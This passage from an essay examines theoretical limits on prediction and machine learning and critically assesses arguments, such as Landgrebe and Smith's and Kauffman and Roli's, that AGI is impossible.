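The proof relies on letting the range become infinite or empty. If α_t falls below zero, the range becomes infinite, which makes it always right but useless. If α_t rises above one, the range becomes empty and always misses. This keeps α_t from drifting far, so the misses have to balance out. Starting from 0.1, the method can miss at most 23 days in a row before it gives an infinite range.

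The adaptive ranges did well on real share prices. Gibbs and Candès predicted the daily volatility of 12 shares, using a standard financial model refitted each day to the previous 1,250 trading days. They present in detail four shares for which ordinary conformal ranges clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose swings in 2008 the ordinary ranges missed. For those four, the adaptive ranges contained the actual volatility about 90% of the time in every two-year window, and the rate varied no more than chance would produce. The adaptive ranges also performed well on the other eight.

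*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) notes that this guarantee is weaker than the one for exchangeable data, because it covers only the average over the whole stream. Perdomo and Recht show that a forecaster can meet such a guarantee without looking at any data. If the task is to name a level that the outcome will stay below 90% of the time, the forecaster can say "infinity" on nine days out of ten and "minus infinity" on the tenth, and will be right exactly 90% of the time. The experiment with share prices is therefore better evidence for the adaptive method than its theorem is.

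### Learning whenever learning is possible

Hanneke (2017), in *Learning Whenever Learning is Possible*, looks for a method that succeeds whenever any method could, rather than one that copes with every opponent. If such a method fails, no other method would have succeeded. The inputs can come from any process, stationary or not, and a fixed but unknown rule gives the right answer for each. A method succeeds if its average error goes to zero in the long run, whatever the rule is.

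How much a method can achieve depends on what information it receives after training. A spam filter might stay fixed, adjust to incoming mail without labels, or also receive the correct label after each decision. Hanneke proved that no single fixed filter succeeds in every case where some fixed filter could. A filter that adjusts to unlabelled mail can succeed in all of those cases. With labels, learning is possible for a wider range of processes, and Blanchard (2022), in *Universal Online Learning*, found a method that succeeds for all of them, a variant of nearest-neighbour prediction, which gives each new case the answer of the most similar earlier one.

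For the two kinds of filter that get no further labels, the condition limits how often unusual inputs turn up. Whenever a series of ever-narrower categories of input shrinks to nothing, the long-run share of inputs that fall into them must shrink to nothing too. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on without end fail this condition. The category "numbers above k" shrinks to nothing as k grows, but every input after the first k falls into it, so its long-run share stays at 100%. Every input in this sequence is new, so past answers don't help if the rule can be anything at all.

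This assumption is much weaker than stationarity. The mail could switch between languages at any time and in any order, as long as a finite number of kinds of message make up nearly all of it in the long run. But the rule has to stay fixed, so the result doesn't cover subscribers who tire of a newsletter and start marking it as spam. Hanneke also argues that no statistical test can reliably tell from the data whether learning is possible, so the critics of AI are right that learning rests on an assumption nobody can check.

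### A stable process that defeats every method

Stability is not enough for prediction either. David Bailey in 1976 and Boris Ryabko in 1988 showed that no single forecasting method converges on the true next-step probabilities for every stationary ergodic process, even if the only outcomes are 0 and 1. Bailey never published his proof and Ryabko only sketched his, so *Limits to consistent on-line forecasting for ergodic time series* (Györfi, Morvai and Yakowitz, 1998) gives a full one.

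The process moves through an endless series of hidden states, numbered from 0. It always goes from state 0 to state 1 and then to state 2. From there on, each step has an equal chance of moving up one state or returning to 0. The forecaster sees only a label for the current state, which is 0 for states 0 and 1, and 1 for every even state from 2 upward. An opponent who knows the forecasting method chooses the labels for the odd states from 3 upward.

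When the counter first reaches a new even rung, the forecaster has no record of what comes above it. If the method is then more likely than not to give the next label at least a 25% chance of being 1, the opponent labels the next rung 0. The true chance is then zero, because dropping back also produces a 0. If the method is more likely to give a lower figure, the opponent labels the next rung 1, which makes the true chance 50%. Either way, the forecast is often wrong by at least 25 percentage points. The opponent fixes all the labels in advance, so the statistics of the process never change. The theorem is that errors of this size recur forever with a probability of at least one in eight.

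Large errors become rare, because each new even rung is about four times as hard to reach as the last. Györfi and colleagues note that other methods achieve a weaker kind of convergence, in which the probability of a large error on any given day goes to zero. If the next outcome depends only on a fixed number of recent ones, counting what followed each pattern in the past is enough. The theorem therefore rules out a method that eventually stops making large errors on every stable process, but it allows one that is nearly always accurate.

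Ergodicity matters less here than one might expect. Györfi and colleagues observe that a non-ergodic stationary process is a mixture of ergodic ones. In the earlier example of a bag with a two-headed and a two-tailed coin, one toss shows which coin was drawn, and every later toss is predictable.

Hanneke's hope of a method that succeeds wherever success is possible also has limits. Ryabko and Ryabko (2015) state one in their title, *Predicting the outcomes of every process for which an asymptotically accurate stationary predictor exists is impossible*.

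The critics are therefore wrong to use stability as the test of what can be predicted. Without stability, Hedge still has a useful guarantee and Hanneke's learners can still reach an average error of zero, while every method fails on the ladder despite its stability.

### What someone has to list in advance

These examples do less to weaken the other half of the critics' premise, that prediction needs a fixed list of possibilities, because in each one the possible outcomes could be specified beforehand. Hart's rainmaker chooses between rain and no rain, and the minimax theorem requires both players to have finitely many options. A free throw is either a hit or a miss. Volatility can take any value, but it is always a number.

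One reply is to add a category for every outcome not on the forecaster's list. The forecaster could then predict the chance that one of these outcomes will happen tomorrow, and could even be calibrated. That would help an insurer decide how much money to hold in reserve, but it would be less helpful to someone who has to know what will happen in order to prepare for it.

Hedge needs less than the other methods because it uses the forecasters' losses, not the outcomes themselves. The event can be of a kind nobody imagined, as long as someone can afterwards give each forecaster a score between 0 and 1. Hedge does need a list of forecasters, but *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) extends exponential weights to let new ones join over time. Someone still has to supply the new forecasters, as with the Saturday forecast.

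The limit on the score also matters. A total regret of 107 is tolerable if failing to predict a pandemic counts no more than failing to predict a shower. Blanchard, Cosson and Hanneke (2022), in *Universal Online Learning with Unbounded Losses*, studied what happens when the loss from a single mistake has no upper limit. A learner can then learn every possible rule only if the process produces a finite number of different inputs, in which case it can memorise the answers.

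Of these theorems, this one comes closest to the critics' claim that learning needs a closed world. It requires the list of inputs to be finite, though nobody has to know the list beforehand. It also requires success on every conceivable rule, including rules that give similar cases unrelated answers. The compression experiments suggest that real problems seldom follow such rules. When the rules are more orderly, a learner may do well on inputs it has never seen, even if mistakes are very serious.

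## The argument from non-ergodic complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith's case that machines must fail, and don't merely lack a guarantee, depends on the kind of system a brain is.

### The proof

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is at least as intelligent as people, or at least about as good as they are at coping with the problems of the world around them. Their proof has seven steps:

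- **A1.** An AGI would need an intelligence at least comparable to a human's.
- **A2.** The only way to engineer one is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
- **B1.** Emulating a system in software takes a mathematical model that predicts what the system will do.
- **B2.** Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
- **B3.** The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
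- **B4.** So nobody can emulate them in software.
- **C.** So AGI is impossible.

From C they also infer that machines will never start designing ever more intelligent successors. The steps follow from one another, and A1 only restates part of the definition, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject A2, B1, B2 or B3.

Landgrebe and Smith say that by "impossible" they mainly mean that mathematics itself rules out a solution, however good the data and the hardware. This differs from being impossible with today's technology, like a fusion reactor that yields more energy than it uses, or impossible because it would break a law of physics. They apply the claim to animal minds as well. The book denies that anyone could engineer the general intelligence of a crow, and *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) denies it even for insects.

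B2 concerns only models that are both "synoptic" and "adequate", so the everyday modelling of complex systems such as the weather doesn't by itself refute it. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024) quotes the book's definitions of both terms in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. A model is synoptic if someone could use it to build the system or part of it, or to reproduce its behaviour. It is adequate for a list of requirements if what people build from it meets all of them. An adequate model may be almost exact, like Newton's account of the Earth's path around the sun, or approximate, as long as its errors don't affect whether the requirements are met. A weather model can therefore be adequate for deciding whether to take an umbrella tomorrow but useless for choosing the date of a picnic next month.

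### Seven features of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith contrast complex systems with "logic systems", whose behaviour people can predict from equations and rules. Their examples of logic systems include a working steam engine and the solar system's motion under gravity. They put trained neural networks in the same class because each is an algorithm running on a computer, even if it contains billions of numbers.

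Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, sums up the seven features that they ascribe to complex systems:

1. Evolutionary character: elements come and go, and new types of element or interaction can appear.
2. Element-dependent interactions: different kinds of element interact in different ways, as the molecules in a cell do.
3. Force overlay: all four basic forces of physics are typically at work together.
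4. Non-ergodicity: averaging over the system's possible states doesn't reveal the path it will take through them.
5. Drivenness: a supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
6. Context-dependence: the border between the system and its surroundings keeps moving, and so does the range of states open to it.
7. Chaos: tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate some of these with living things. A child who learns to swim can then behave in ways that an earlier model of the child had no variable for, and a housefly behaves erratically behind a window pane because it can't adapt to glass.

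A brain may not have all seven. Simon points out that researchers still debate how chaotic a healthy brain is, and that it may instead stay close to the edge of chaos. But he accepts B3 for the sake of argument, and most critics have focused on the other premises.

The book gives a short argument and a long one for B2. The short one is that every program runs on a computer, which is a logic system, so a program can only model a logic system. Simon replies that this confuses what a computer is with what its program represents. A storm simulation, for example, runs on a logic system but represents a storm. The long argument, which Simon finds much stronger, reviews the known types of mathematical model. It shows that for many tasks nobody has a good enough model and that more computing power alone wouldn't provide one.

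It is less clear how far this extends. The motion of three bodies pulling on one another by gravity has no general exact solution, but approximations were good enough for NASA to land a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and to hit another hard enough to change its path. Simon concedes that space flight is easier to predict than a brain or a market, because the bodies involved stay the same.

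### What ergodicity means

In October 2026, in a paper that also attacks AI benchmarks, Landgrebe and Smith gave the argument a more formal core. They start with a set Ω of possible states, a probability μ(A) for each set of states A, and a rule T that moves the system forward one step. The rule has to preserve the probabilities:

μ(T⁻¹(A)) = μ(A)

Here T⁻¹(A) is the set of states from which the next step leads into A. A set A is invariant if T⁻¹(A) = A, meaning a system that starts inside A never leaves and one that starts outside never enters. The system is ergodic if every invariant set has probability 0 or 1.

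In the earlier example of a bag with a two-headed coin and a two-tailed one, the states in which someone has drawn the two-headed coin form an invariant set. Its probability is 1/2, so the process is not ergodic.

George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system, the average over one long history approaches the average over all possible states:

(1/n) · Σ f(Tᵏx) → E[f], where k runs from 0 to n − 1

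The starting state is x, and f is any quantity with a finite average, such as the number a die shows. Exceptional starting states can exist, but their total probability is zero.

Landgrebe and Smith then call a process non-ergodic with respect to some quantity if its long-run average doesn't exist or can differ from the expected value. They argue that when the process behind the data is non-ergodic, the distribution D₁ that a system meets in use is not the training distribution D₀. They write this as

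D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀

They consider human intelligence and its surroundings to be non-ergodic. They conclude that the formula always holds for both, and that nobody can draw an adequate sample of what human intelligence produces.

The symbol ∪ joins two sets, so the formula most naturally means that some cases that arise in use could never have come from the training distribution. This goes beyond distribution shift, which can happen when familiar cases merely become more or less common.

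### Does non-ergodicity make the future different?

The formula doesn't follow from the definitions. The condition that T preserves the probabilities is stationarity, so any system that meets it has the same distribution at every step, whether or not it is ergodic.

The earlier bag of two trick coins is stationary and non-ergodic, yet one toss makes every later toss predictable. If the bag holds coins of every possible bias, a learner just needs more tosses. When the drawn coin lands heads 70% of the time, the learner knows its bias to within about 3 percentage points after 1,000 tosses, and the next 1,000 tosses will follow the same distribution as the first.

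A fair coin, by contrast, is ergodic, but no method can predict its tosses correctly more than half the time. So ergodicity is neither necessary nor sufficient for successful prediction.

Non-ergodicity does cause trouble when a system learns from one history and is then used in another. A learner that has only seen the 70% coin will do badly on a new coin from the bag. A medical program that has learned from one patient's records could fail on the next patient for the same reason. Landgrebe and Smith are right about this danger, but a learner can reduce it by studying many coins first and then adjusting to the new one. If it has learned that every bias is equally likely, and the new coin lands heads in 8 of its first 10 tosses, the best estimate of the chance of heads is (8 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 75%.

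Their own example of non-ergodicity, Ole Peters's coin-toss gamble, is also learnable. Each toss multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor per round is 1.05, but the typical factor over many rounds is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.949. If everyone starts with 100 euros, the average after 100 rounds is about 13,150 euros, while the median gambler has 52 cents. A few huge winners account for the average, and about 86% of the gamblers have lost money.

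The amounts of money vary wildly, but the process that produces them is simple. In each round the logarithm of a gambler's wealth changes by either +0.405 or −0.511. These changes are i.i.d., so the odds are the same in every round, and their mean is −0.053. A learner could estimate that mean to within about 0.03 from 1,000 rounds of a single gambler's record, which is precise enough to show that the gambler is heading for ruin. Someone who forecast 5% growth for each gambler would be badly wrong, but only because they had averaged the wrong quantity.

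The gamble also shows that one process can be non-ergodic in one quantity (wealth) and ergodic in another (the change in its logarithm). The same is true of Landgrebe and Smith's example of a bottle of water, whose molecules move ergodically when the water is at rest and non-ergodically when someone heats it. People can learn how long a kettle takes to boil without being able to follow the molecules. Anyone who argues from the brain's non-ergodicity therefore has to specify which quantity is non-ergodic and show that intelligence depends on predicting it.

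Landgrebe and Smith partly anticipate this, writing that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which they don't consider regular enough to model in this way. But their argument then depends on a lack of recurring patterns, and they accept that complex systems have many such patterns. In 2021, they listed breathing, heartbeats, sleep and feeding among the animal cycles that people can model. They added that these are only parts of an animal's behaviour, and that no exact model of simple conditioning in honeybees holds from one laboratory to the next.

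The amount of pattern needed depends on the task. One of their 2021 examples was a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco traffic, where a flock of birds might fly low over the road just as a child runs after a ball. They argued that nobody could sample adequate training data for such a place. Driverless cars have since gone into service there. The cars have struggled with some unusual events, including the power cut described earlier, but unrepresentative data have not kept them off the road.

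### Networks that can approximate any function

Defenders of AGI have two theoretical replies to the proof. One uses the universal approximation theorems, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin ε, however small. There is then a neural network g, with a single layer of units between input and output, such that

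|f(x) − g(x)| < ε for every input x in the set

If intelligent behaviour is a function from what someone perceives to what they do, then some neural network can approximate that function as closely as desired.

Landgrebe and Smith raise three objections. The theorem shows that a suitable network exists, but not that training on a finite amount of data will find it. It covers a fixed function on a bounded set of inputs, whereas natural systems are open and keep changing. It also assumes there is a stable function to approximate, and they doubt that one exists for intelligence.

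The objection about training is correct, and it is enough to show that AGI doesn't follow from the theorem. The doubt about whether a stable function exists is weaker. A woman may answer "How are you?" differently on Monday and on Friday, so her answer isn't a function of the question alone. But it could be a function of the question and everything that has happened to her since Monday, and a network can take that history as input.

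Landgrebe and Smith accept that neural networks can represent the right function, but Simon thinks they undervalue this. They present the theorem as evidence that networks only fit curves, and he answers that being able to fit any continuous curve is a remarkable achievement.

### Simulating a brain from physics

The other reply draws on physics. The Church–Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute anything that a person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle, now known as the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Deutsch had a quantum computer in mind, because an ordinary one can't perfectly simulate quantum systems. Since a brain is a finite physical system, such a computer should be able to simulate it.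 Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous entry in the blog's reviewing contest, cited the principle as one reason to think the question of AGI is still open.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They add that a simulation would need the brain's equations and its exact starting state, which means describing about 10²⁶ interacting particles and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. They also argue that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one history of one brain and would not be a predictive model of an open environment.

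Landgrebe and Smith are right that the principle is unproven, and the number of particles makes it very unlikely that anyone will ever copy a brain from its physics. But that is a limit on what people can measure. They now describe their thesis as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, and say it is compatible with simulation being possible in principle. This is much weaker than the book's claim that the models would be impossible even with better data.

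The point about a single history doesn't support the book's argument, because a person also lives through only one history and has no predictive model of the open environment either. A simulation that coped with that environment as well as a person does would already be an AGI by the book's definition.

### Do people cope with complex systems?

The book's proof is about emulating the brain, but a second argument behind it is about the brain's surroundings. Simon reconstructs it as follows. Some complex systems in the environment cannot be modelled adequately and synoptically, yet people cope with them. If brains were computers, they could cope only by having adequate and synoptic models of these systems, so brains are not computers.

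Simon thinks this argument uses "cope" in two senses. It could mean doing as well as someone who had adequate and synoptic models of the weather, the markets and other people, which nobody does. People who can't tell whether it will rain pack both an umbrella and suntan lotion, most investors fail to beat the market, and voters elect con men. Or "cope" could mean only muddling through, which people do with rules of thumb and rough estimates that a computer can also use. He adds that imperfect computer models are arguably the best tool people have for dealing with hurricanes.

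The dilemma also bears on B2, because whether a model is adequate depends on the requirements. By the book's own definition, an AGI needs to cope only about as well as people do. Landgrebe and Smith would therefore have to show that no model can support coping even that well, and the difficulty of predicting a complex system exactly doesn't show this.

Rapaport makes a similar case from driving and conversation. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof. No human driver has it, and Rapaport would instead ask whether the cars have fewer serious accidents in total. Landgrebe and Smith also count a machine's failure to understand a pun against it, but Rapaport points out that people miss puns too. Humans face the same complicated world as machines, with equally incomplete knowledge.

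Rapaport goes too far when he says that the book uses "adequate" to mean "perfect", because its definition allows any error that doesn't matter for the task. But the demand for proof-like reliability in a car does set a standard that people don't meet.

In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith described human coping in a way that avoids Simon's dilemma. They wrote that nobody can model non-ergodic processes mathematically, but that the brain can respond to them adequately "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. On this view, people react well to events in complex systems without predicting those systems.

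Such reactions probably do not come without preparation. An adult who handles an unfamiliar emergency has decades of experience, in a body and brain that evolved over a very long time. In their 2021 paper, Landgrebe and Smith themselves trace intelligence to an immense series of processes in natural selection. If "without preparation" means only that the person has never met this exact situation, a spam filter also reacts without preparation when it correctly sorts a message unlike any it has processed. People can handle much bigger surprises than a spam filter can, but this is a difference in degree that tests can measure.

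The reply also weakens the proof. If a brain can respond well to events it has no model of, then responding well doesn't require such a model, and a machine's lack of one is no reason to expect it to fail. Landgrebe and Smith can still say that only a brain can do this and that nobody can emulate a brain, but then the proof depends entirely on A2 and the B premises.

### Copying one brain or building another

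Emulating a brain could mean copying a particular one or making a new one of the same general kind. Simon argues that the proof works at most against copying. People can build models that behave like hurricanes, even though nobody can predict exactly where and when a given hurricane will reach land. Similarly, a program might have human-level intelligence without making the same choices as any actual person. The difference matters to people who hope to live on as software, but an AGI doesn't have to be a copy of anyone.

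The program doesn't even have to resemble a typical human. Simon compares it to the SP-1200, a drum machine and sampler from the 1980s that couldn't reproduce all the fine timing of a human drummer. Musicians still made music with it, despite its stiff rhythm.

These comparisons leave a possibility open, but they don't show that anyone can realise it. People who simulate hurricanes know the physics of air and water in some detail, while brain researchers have nothing comparable. Astral Codex Ten's 2023 review gives an example that favours Landgrebe and Smith. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 nerve cells, and researchers have mapped all the connections between them, but they still couldn't model the worm's behaviour when the review appeared.

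This makes emulation look like a poor route to AGI, but Rapaport rejects A2, the claim that it is the only route. He distinguishes emulating a process, which means reproducing its inner steps, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any method. He says most AI researchers aim only at simulation, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that people can fly without understanding feathers. Language models support him to some extent, because their developers trained them on text without first working out how the brain produces it. Landgrebe and Smith classify language models as partial models of a complex system, and deny that anyone can capture all of human cognition this way. They may be right, but A2 doesn't settle whether a partial model can do enough, which has to be tested by experiment.

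Landgrebe and Smith could still claim that intelligence requires a system with the seven features, however it is built. Simon replies that digital systems can have them too. One of his examples is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. The rules are simple, but often the only way to find out what a pattern will do is to run it. He also points to neural networks during training. Their internal numbers keep changing, small differences can lead them to different solutions, and they can get stuck in one region of the possible values, which makes the process non-ergodic.

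These examples fit some of the features better than others. The Game of Life can be chaotic, but each of its cells is always either on or off, so its possible states are fixed from the start. Landgrebe and Smith say a complex system can acquire new variables. A neural network in training likewise adjusts a fixed set of numbers. Simon's last example, living nerve cells that researchers grow and program in the laboratory, avoids this problem, but it isn't a digital computer.

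### From "nobody knows how" to "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith compare an AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Rapaport thinks the comparison fails because an AGI, unlike a perpetual motion machine, would not break the known laws of physics. Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, so they could hardly claim that an AGI would break those laws.

Rapaport's distinction between practical and logical impossibility applies to B2. In his reading, the book gives evidence that no currently known mathematics can model complex systems well enough, but not that no mathematics ever could. The book says at one point that mathematicians will of course discover new types of model. It then says that the necessary revolution would have to be greater than the invention of calculus, and that leading figures such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg had ruled it out. Rapaport answers that prehistoric hunters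 couldn't have imagined calculus either, and that the opinion of great physicists is not a proof.

The book cites the halting problem, which has a real impossibility proof, as an example of mathematical impossibility. The problem is to write a program that can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop on that input. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that runs forever if the first predicts that it will stop, and stops if the first predicts that it will run forever. Either prediction would be wrong, so the first program can't exist. Rapaport finds no argument of this kind about brains in the book.

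The closest thing he finds is a passage arguing that any approximation of a complex system will drift away from reality exponentially fast. That is a serious problem for long forecasts, but a system that keeps receiving new data can correct its errors before they grow, as a weather service does by starting each day's forecast from new measurements.

The 2021 paper supports Rapaport's reading, because in it Landgrebe and Smith allow that the necessary methods may one day exist, though only if mathematics and physics change fundamentally. Their evidence makes that look hard, and it may never happen, but "may never" is not the conclusion of their proof.

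Astral Codex Ten's reviewer reaches a similar verdict, describing the book's premises as "strong but leaky propositions". The reviewer also suggests a different conclusion from the same material. People often build things they don't understand, so the limits of modelling may not prevent them from building intelligent machines, but may prevent them from formally guaranteeing that such machines are safe. This conclusion fits the premises better than C does, because it requires only that nobody can fully predict a complex system, not that nobody can make one.

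### A proof about computing time

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a 2024 paper by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, offers the kind of mathematical proof that Rapaport asks for. It argues that producing human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computing time needed would grow beyond any practical limit. Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, van Rooij and colleagues treat the idea that cognition is a form of computation as a useful tool. They also grant the engineer a fixed distribution to learn from, so their argument doesn't depend on non-ergodicity.

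Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof and disputes it. In the proof, an engineer can draw examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The engineer must find a program, no longer than a given length, that chooses suitable behaviour at least slightly more often than random guessing would. The method for finding the program only has to succeed with a reasonable probability.

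Van Rooij and colleagues connect this task to a problem already known to be intractable. Someone receives strings of zeros and ones, each labeled 0 or 1. Either some short and efficient program predicts every label correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to determine which is true. A method that could solve the engineer's task for every possible source of data would also solve this problem, because one could run it on the strings and check whether the resulting program beats chance. So no such practical method exists.

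Guerzhoy objects to the words "every possible source". The engineer needs to learn only from human behaviour, which is highly structured. Human chess moves follow the rules of chess, for instance, and photographs have regularities that random dots lack. A method could learn from human data and still fail on the artificial sources that make the general problem hard.

He supports this by applying the proof to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to human behaviour, so the same steps would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection that neural networks have classified successfully since 2012. They would even show that no program can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones. Like the no-free-lunch theorems, the proof covers all possible data, so we can conclude little from it about the data people actually have.

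One could try to repair the proof by finding some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. For example, if a person encrypts messages with a secret random key, nobody could learn to predict the output without the key. But no one would expect an AGI to predict it either. Guerzhoy thinks a successful repair would need a precise mathematical description of human-like behaviour. It would probably also have to account for the built-in biases of learning systems, because the right bias can make a hard task easy, as the design of image-recognition networks did for photographs. He doesn't claim that such a proof is impossible, or that he has shown human behaviour to be learnable.

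## The argument that new possibilities cannot be listed in advance

Kauffman and his co-authors argue that living nature keeps producing new kinds of possibility that nobody could have listed beforehand. If they are right, a program that works from a fixed list will eventually miss something that an organism could use.

Their standard example is the swim bladder, a gas-filled organ that helps many fish stay at one depth. Kauffman and Roli (2021), in *The World Is Not a Theorem*, describe how it probably evolved from the lungs of early fish. Water got into a lung, and the mix of air and water could then indicate whether the fish would sink or float. Natural selection, which had favoured lungs for breathing, could now favour them for this second function too. Similarly, feathers kept animals warm before they helped any to fly, and some proteins in the lens of the eye began as enzymes.

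### The adjacent possible

Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for the things that are one step away from what already exists. For example, a swim bladder is one step away only for a fish that has lungs. Each step brings new ones within reach. Once fish have swim bladders, a worm can evolve to live inside them, as one parasite of eels has done. Selection favoured the swim bladder because it helped the fish, and the home for worms was a by-product.

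Physics usually starts from a fixed set of possibilities. On a billiard table, the edges and the number of balls determine every possible combination of positions and speeds before anyone plays, and the laws of motion then determine the balls' paths. Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Kauffman argued in a 2012 paper, *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere*, that no such laws fix the course of evolution. A law of motion needs variables, and Kauffman and Roli say that the variables that matter in evolution keep changing. An elephant's ability to cool itself by spraying water from its trunk affects whether it survives a hot day, but nobody describing the earth before trunks existed would have included a variable for it. "Enablement" means making something possible without making it inevitable, as lungs did for swim bladders.

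Kauffman and Roli also call the universe non-ergodic above the level of atoms. They mean that it will never have time to try everything. Life builds proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20²⁰⁰ possible proteins with a length of 200, or about 10²⁶⁰. Suppose that each of the universe's 10⁸⁰ particles had made a new one every 10⁻⁴³ seconds, roughly the shortest time in physics, since the Big Bang 10¹⁷ seconds ago. They would have made 10¹⁴⁰ by now, and the full set would take 10¹²⁰ times the age of the universe. (Kauffman and Roli give a figure of 10³⁷, but their own inputs produce the larger one.)

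The calculation shows that only a tiny share of possible things will ever exist. But proteins are a poor example of possibilities that nobody can list, because one sentence can describe them all as the strings of 200 letters from an alphabet of 20. *Informational Resilience in the Human Cognitive Ecology* criticises Kauffman and Roli for overemphasising non-ergodicity, arguing that the ways people use things also recur and stay stable over time. Kauffman and Roli accept that non-ergodicity alone would only limit how many futures a computer could work through, so their main argument rests on affordances.

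### The uses of an engine block

Kauffman and Roli's main example of an object with many affordances, or possible uses, is an engine block. It drives a car, but it can also be the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts on its corners. These uses have no natural order, and nobody can deduce one from another.

Kauffman and Roli also argue that the number of uses of an object such as a screwdriver is indefinite. No particular number, such as 17 or 213, is right, and nobody could know whether the number is infinite. New uses also depend on what else exists, so nobody could have used a screwdriver to short an electrical connection in 1265.

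They conclude that the uses of an object do not form a mathematical set. Under standard set theory's axiom of extensionality, two sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. Kauffman and Roli say the axiom fails here because nobody can prove whether the uses of a screwdriver are the same as those of an engine block. They then try to show that numbers cannot be defined for uses either. One definition of zero is the set of all sets with no members. The nearest equivalent would be the set of objects with no uses, and they say there are no such objects. They argue that without zero or an order, we cannot count uses, and so cannot write equations or build a mathematical model of how affordances arise.

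This argument doesn't work as it stands. By extensionality, two sets are the same if they have the same members, whether or not anyone can prove that they do. The halting problem shows that no method can always tell whether a program will eventually stop, yet mathematicians treat the programs that do stop as a well-defined set. A set's members also don't need to have a natural order or be deducible from one another. Zero exists whether or not every object has a use.

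A better reason for doubt is that "a use" is vague. Opening a tin of paint and opening a tin of varnish might be one use or two, but any two members of a set must be definitely the same or definitely different. Kauffman and Roli could also reject the standard definition of a set. They compare affordances to real numbers in intuitionistic mathematics, where a number can be a process that develops over time. But intuitionists still use numbers and equations, and scientists model many things with vague boundaries, such as diseases. Kauffman and Roli themselves say that they mean "impossible for humans", and that someone may invent a new kind of mathematics for the purpose.

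Even if these objections are right, nobody today can in practice list every use that people will have found for a screwdriver in a thousand years. Kauffman and Roli add that without a list of outcomes, nobody can assign probabilities to them (Knightian uncertainty) or estimate how wrong a model will be. In a chaotic system such as the weather, by contrast, forecasters at least know what could happen.

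### From "cannot be listed" to "not algorithmic"

In their 2022 paper on organisms, Roli and colleagues turned this into an argument about AI:

1. General intelligence requires an ability to find and use new affordances.
2. Nobody can list an object's affordances in advance.
3. An algorithm works by deduction from a predefined stock of objects, properties and operations, which they call its ontology.
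4. So an algorithm can find only affordances that its ontology already contains or implies.
5. So no algorithm can have general intelligence.

Improvised repairs illustrate the argument. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a rag soaked in wax, push it into the hole and hold it there with duct tape. The repair uses a few properties of each object, which aren't necessarily the ones its maker cared about.

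Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to LEGO bricks. The bricks can be combined in a huge number of ways, or an unlimited number if more bricks keep arriving, but the ways of joining two bricks are fixed. With sticky tape and a cutter, a builder can make pieces of any shape and join them anywhere. Roli and colleagues say people can work in this second world but algorithms can't.

Jaeger and his co-authors draw a similar contrast between small and large worlds in *Naturalizing relevance realization*. A small world is closed, like chess. A woman whose kettle breaks before breakfast is in a large world. She could heat water in a saucepan, knock on a neighbour's door or drink juice. Before she can compare these options, she has to notice which of the countless facts about her kitchen matter. The paper calls this relevance realization and argues that no algorithm can do it, because an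 algorithm needs a well-defined problem to start from.

Roli and colleagues argue that giving the program a body would not help. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only an engine block. Moving at random, it may bump into the block and register that the corners are hard and sharp. But it has no way to determine that hardness will matter and that moving the block to the left won't. If the task takes several such steps, and no single step brings visible progress, success is "blind luck over some unknown time scale".

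This is a real difficulty for robots, but a process can find a new function without having it on a list, as evolution did with the swim bladder. No fish knew that a lung could measure buoyancy. Some fish had lungs that happened to help, and those fish left more offspring. A robot that tries things in the real world and repeats whatever cracks a coconut is using the same method, though the method may be hopelessly slow.

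Roli and colleagues would answer that evolution is open-ended only because organisms have goals of their own. They point to Avida, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves, compete and evolve. Some of the programs become parasites or predators, but they can feed only on things that the simulation's designers set up as possible food. This is a fair criticism of Avida, whose whole world is software, but it applies less well to a robot, because a real object, such as a coconut, has properties that no programmer had to supply.

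Roli and colleagues also consider the objection that deep learning, which trains large neural networks, finds patterns that nobody specified. They reply that people still choose which variables to measure and which score the system should maximise. That is true of much machine learning, but someone can choose a score without knowing all the ways to achieve it. Roli and colleagues also hold that mathematical insight is not algorithmic, although AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures.

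Their conclusion has limits. They are open to robots built from living cells, and they accept, following the biologist Robert Rosen, that algorithms can model many and perhaps most of an organism's behaviours. In their view, people can always extend a model to cover a behaviour it missed, but will never finish doing so. This is a much weaker claim than step 5. If a machine's model grew each time it failed, the model would never be complete, but no person's understanding of the world is complete either.

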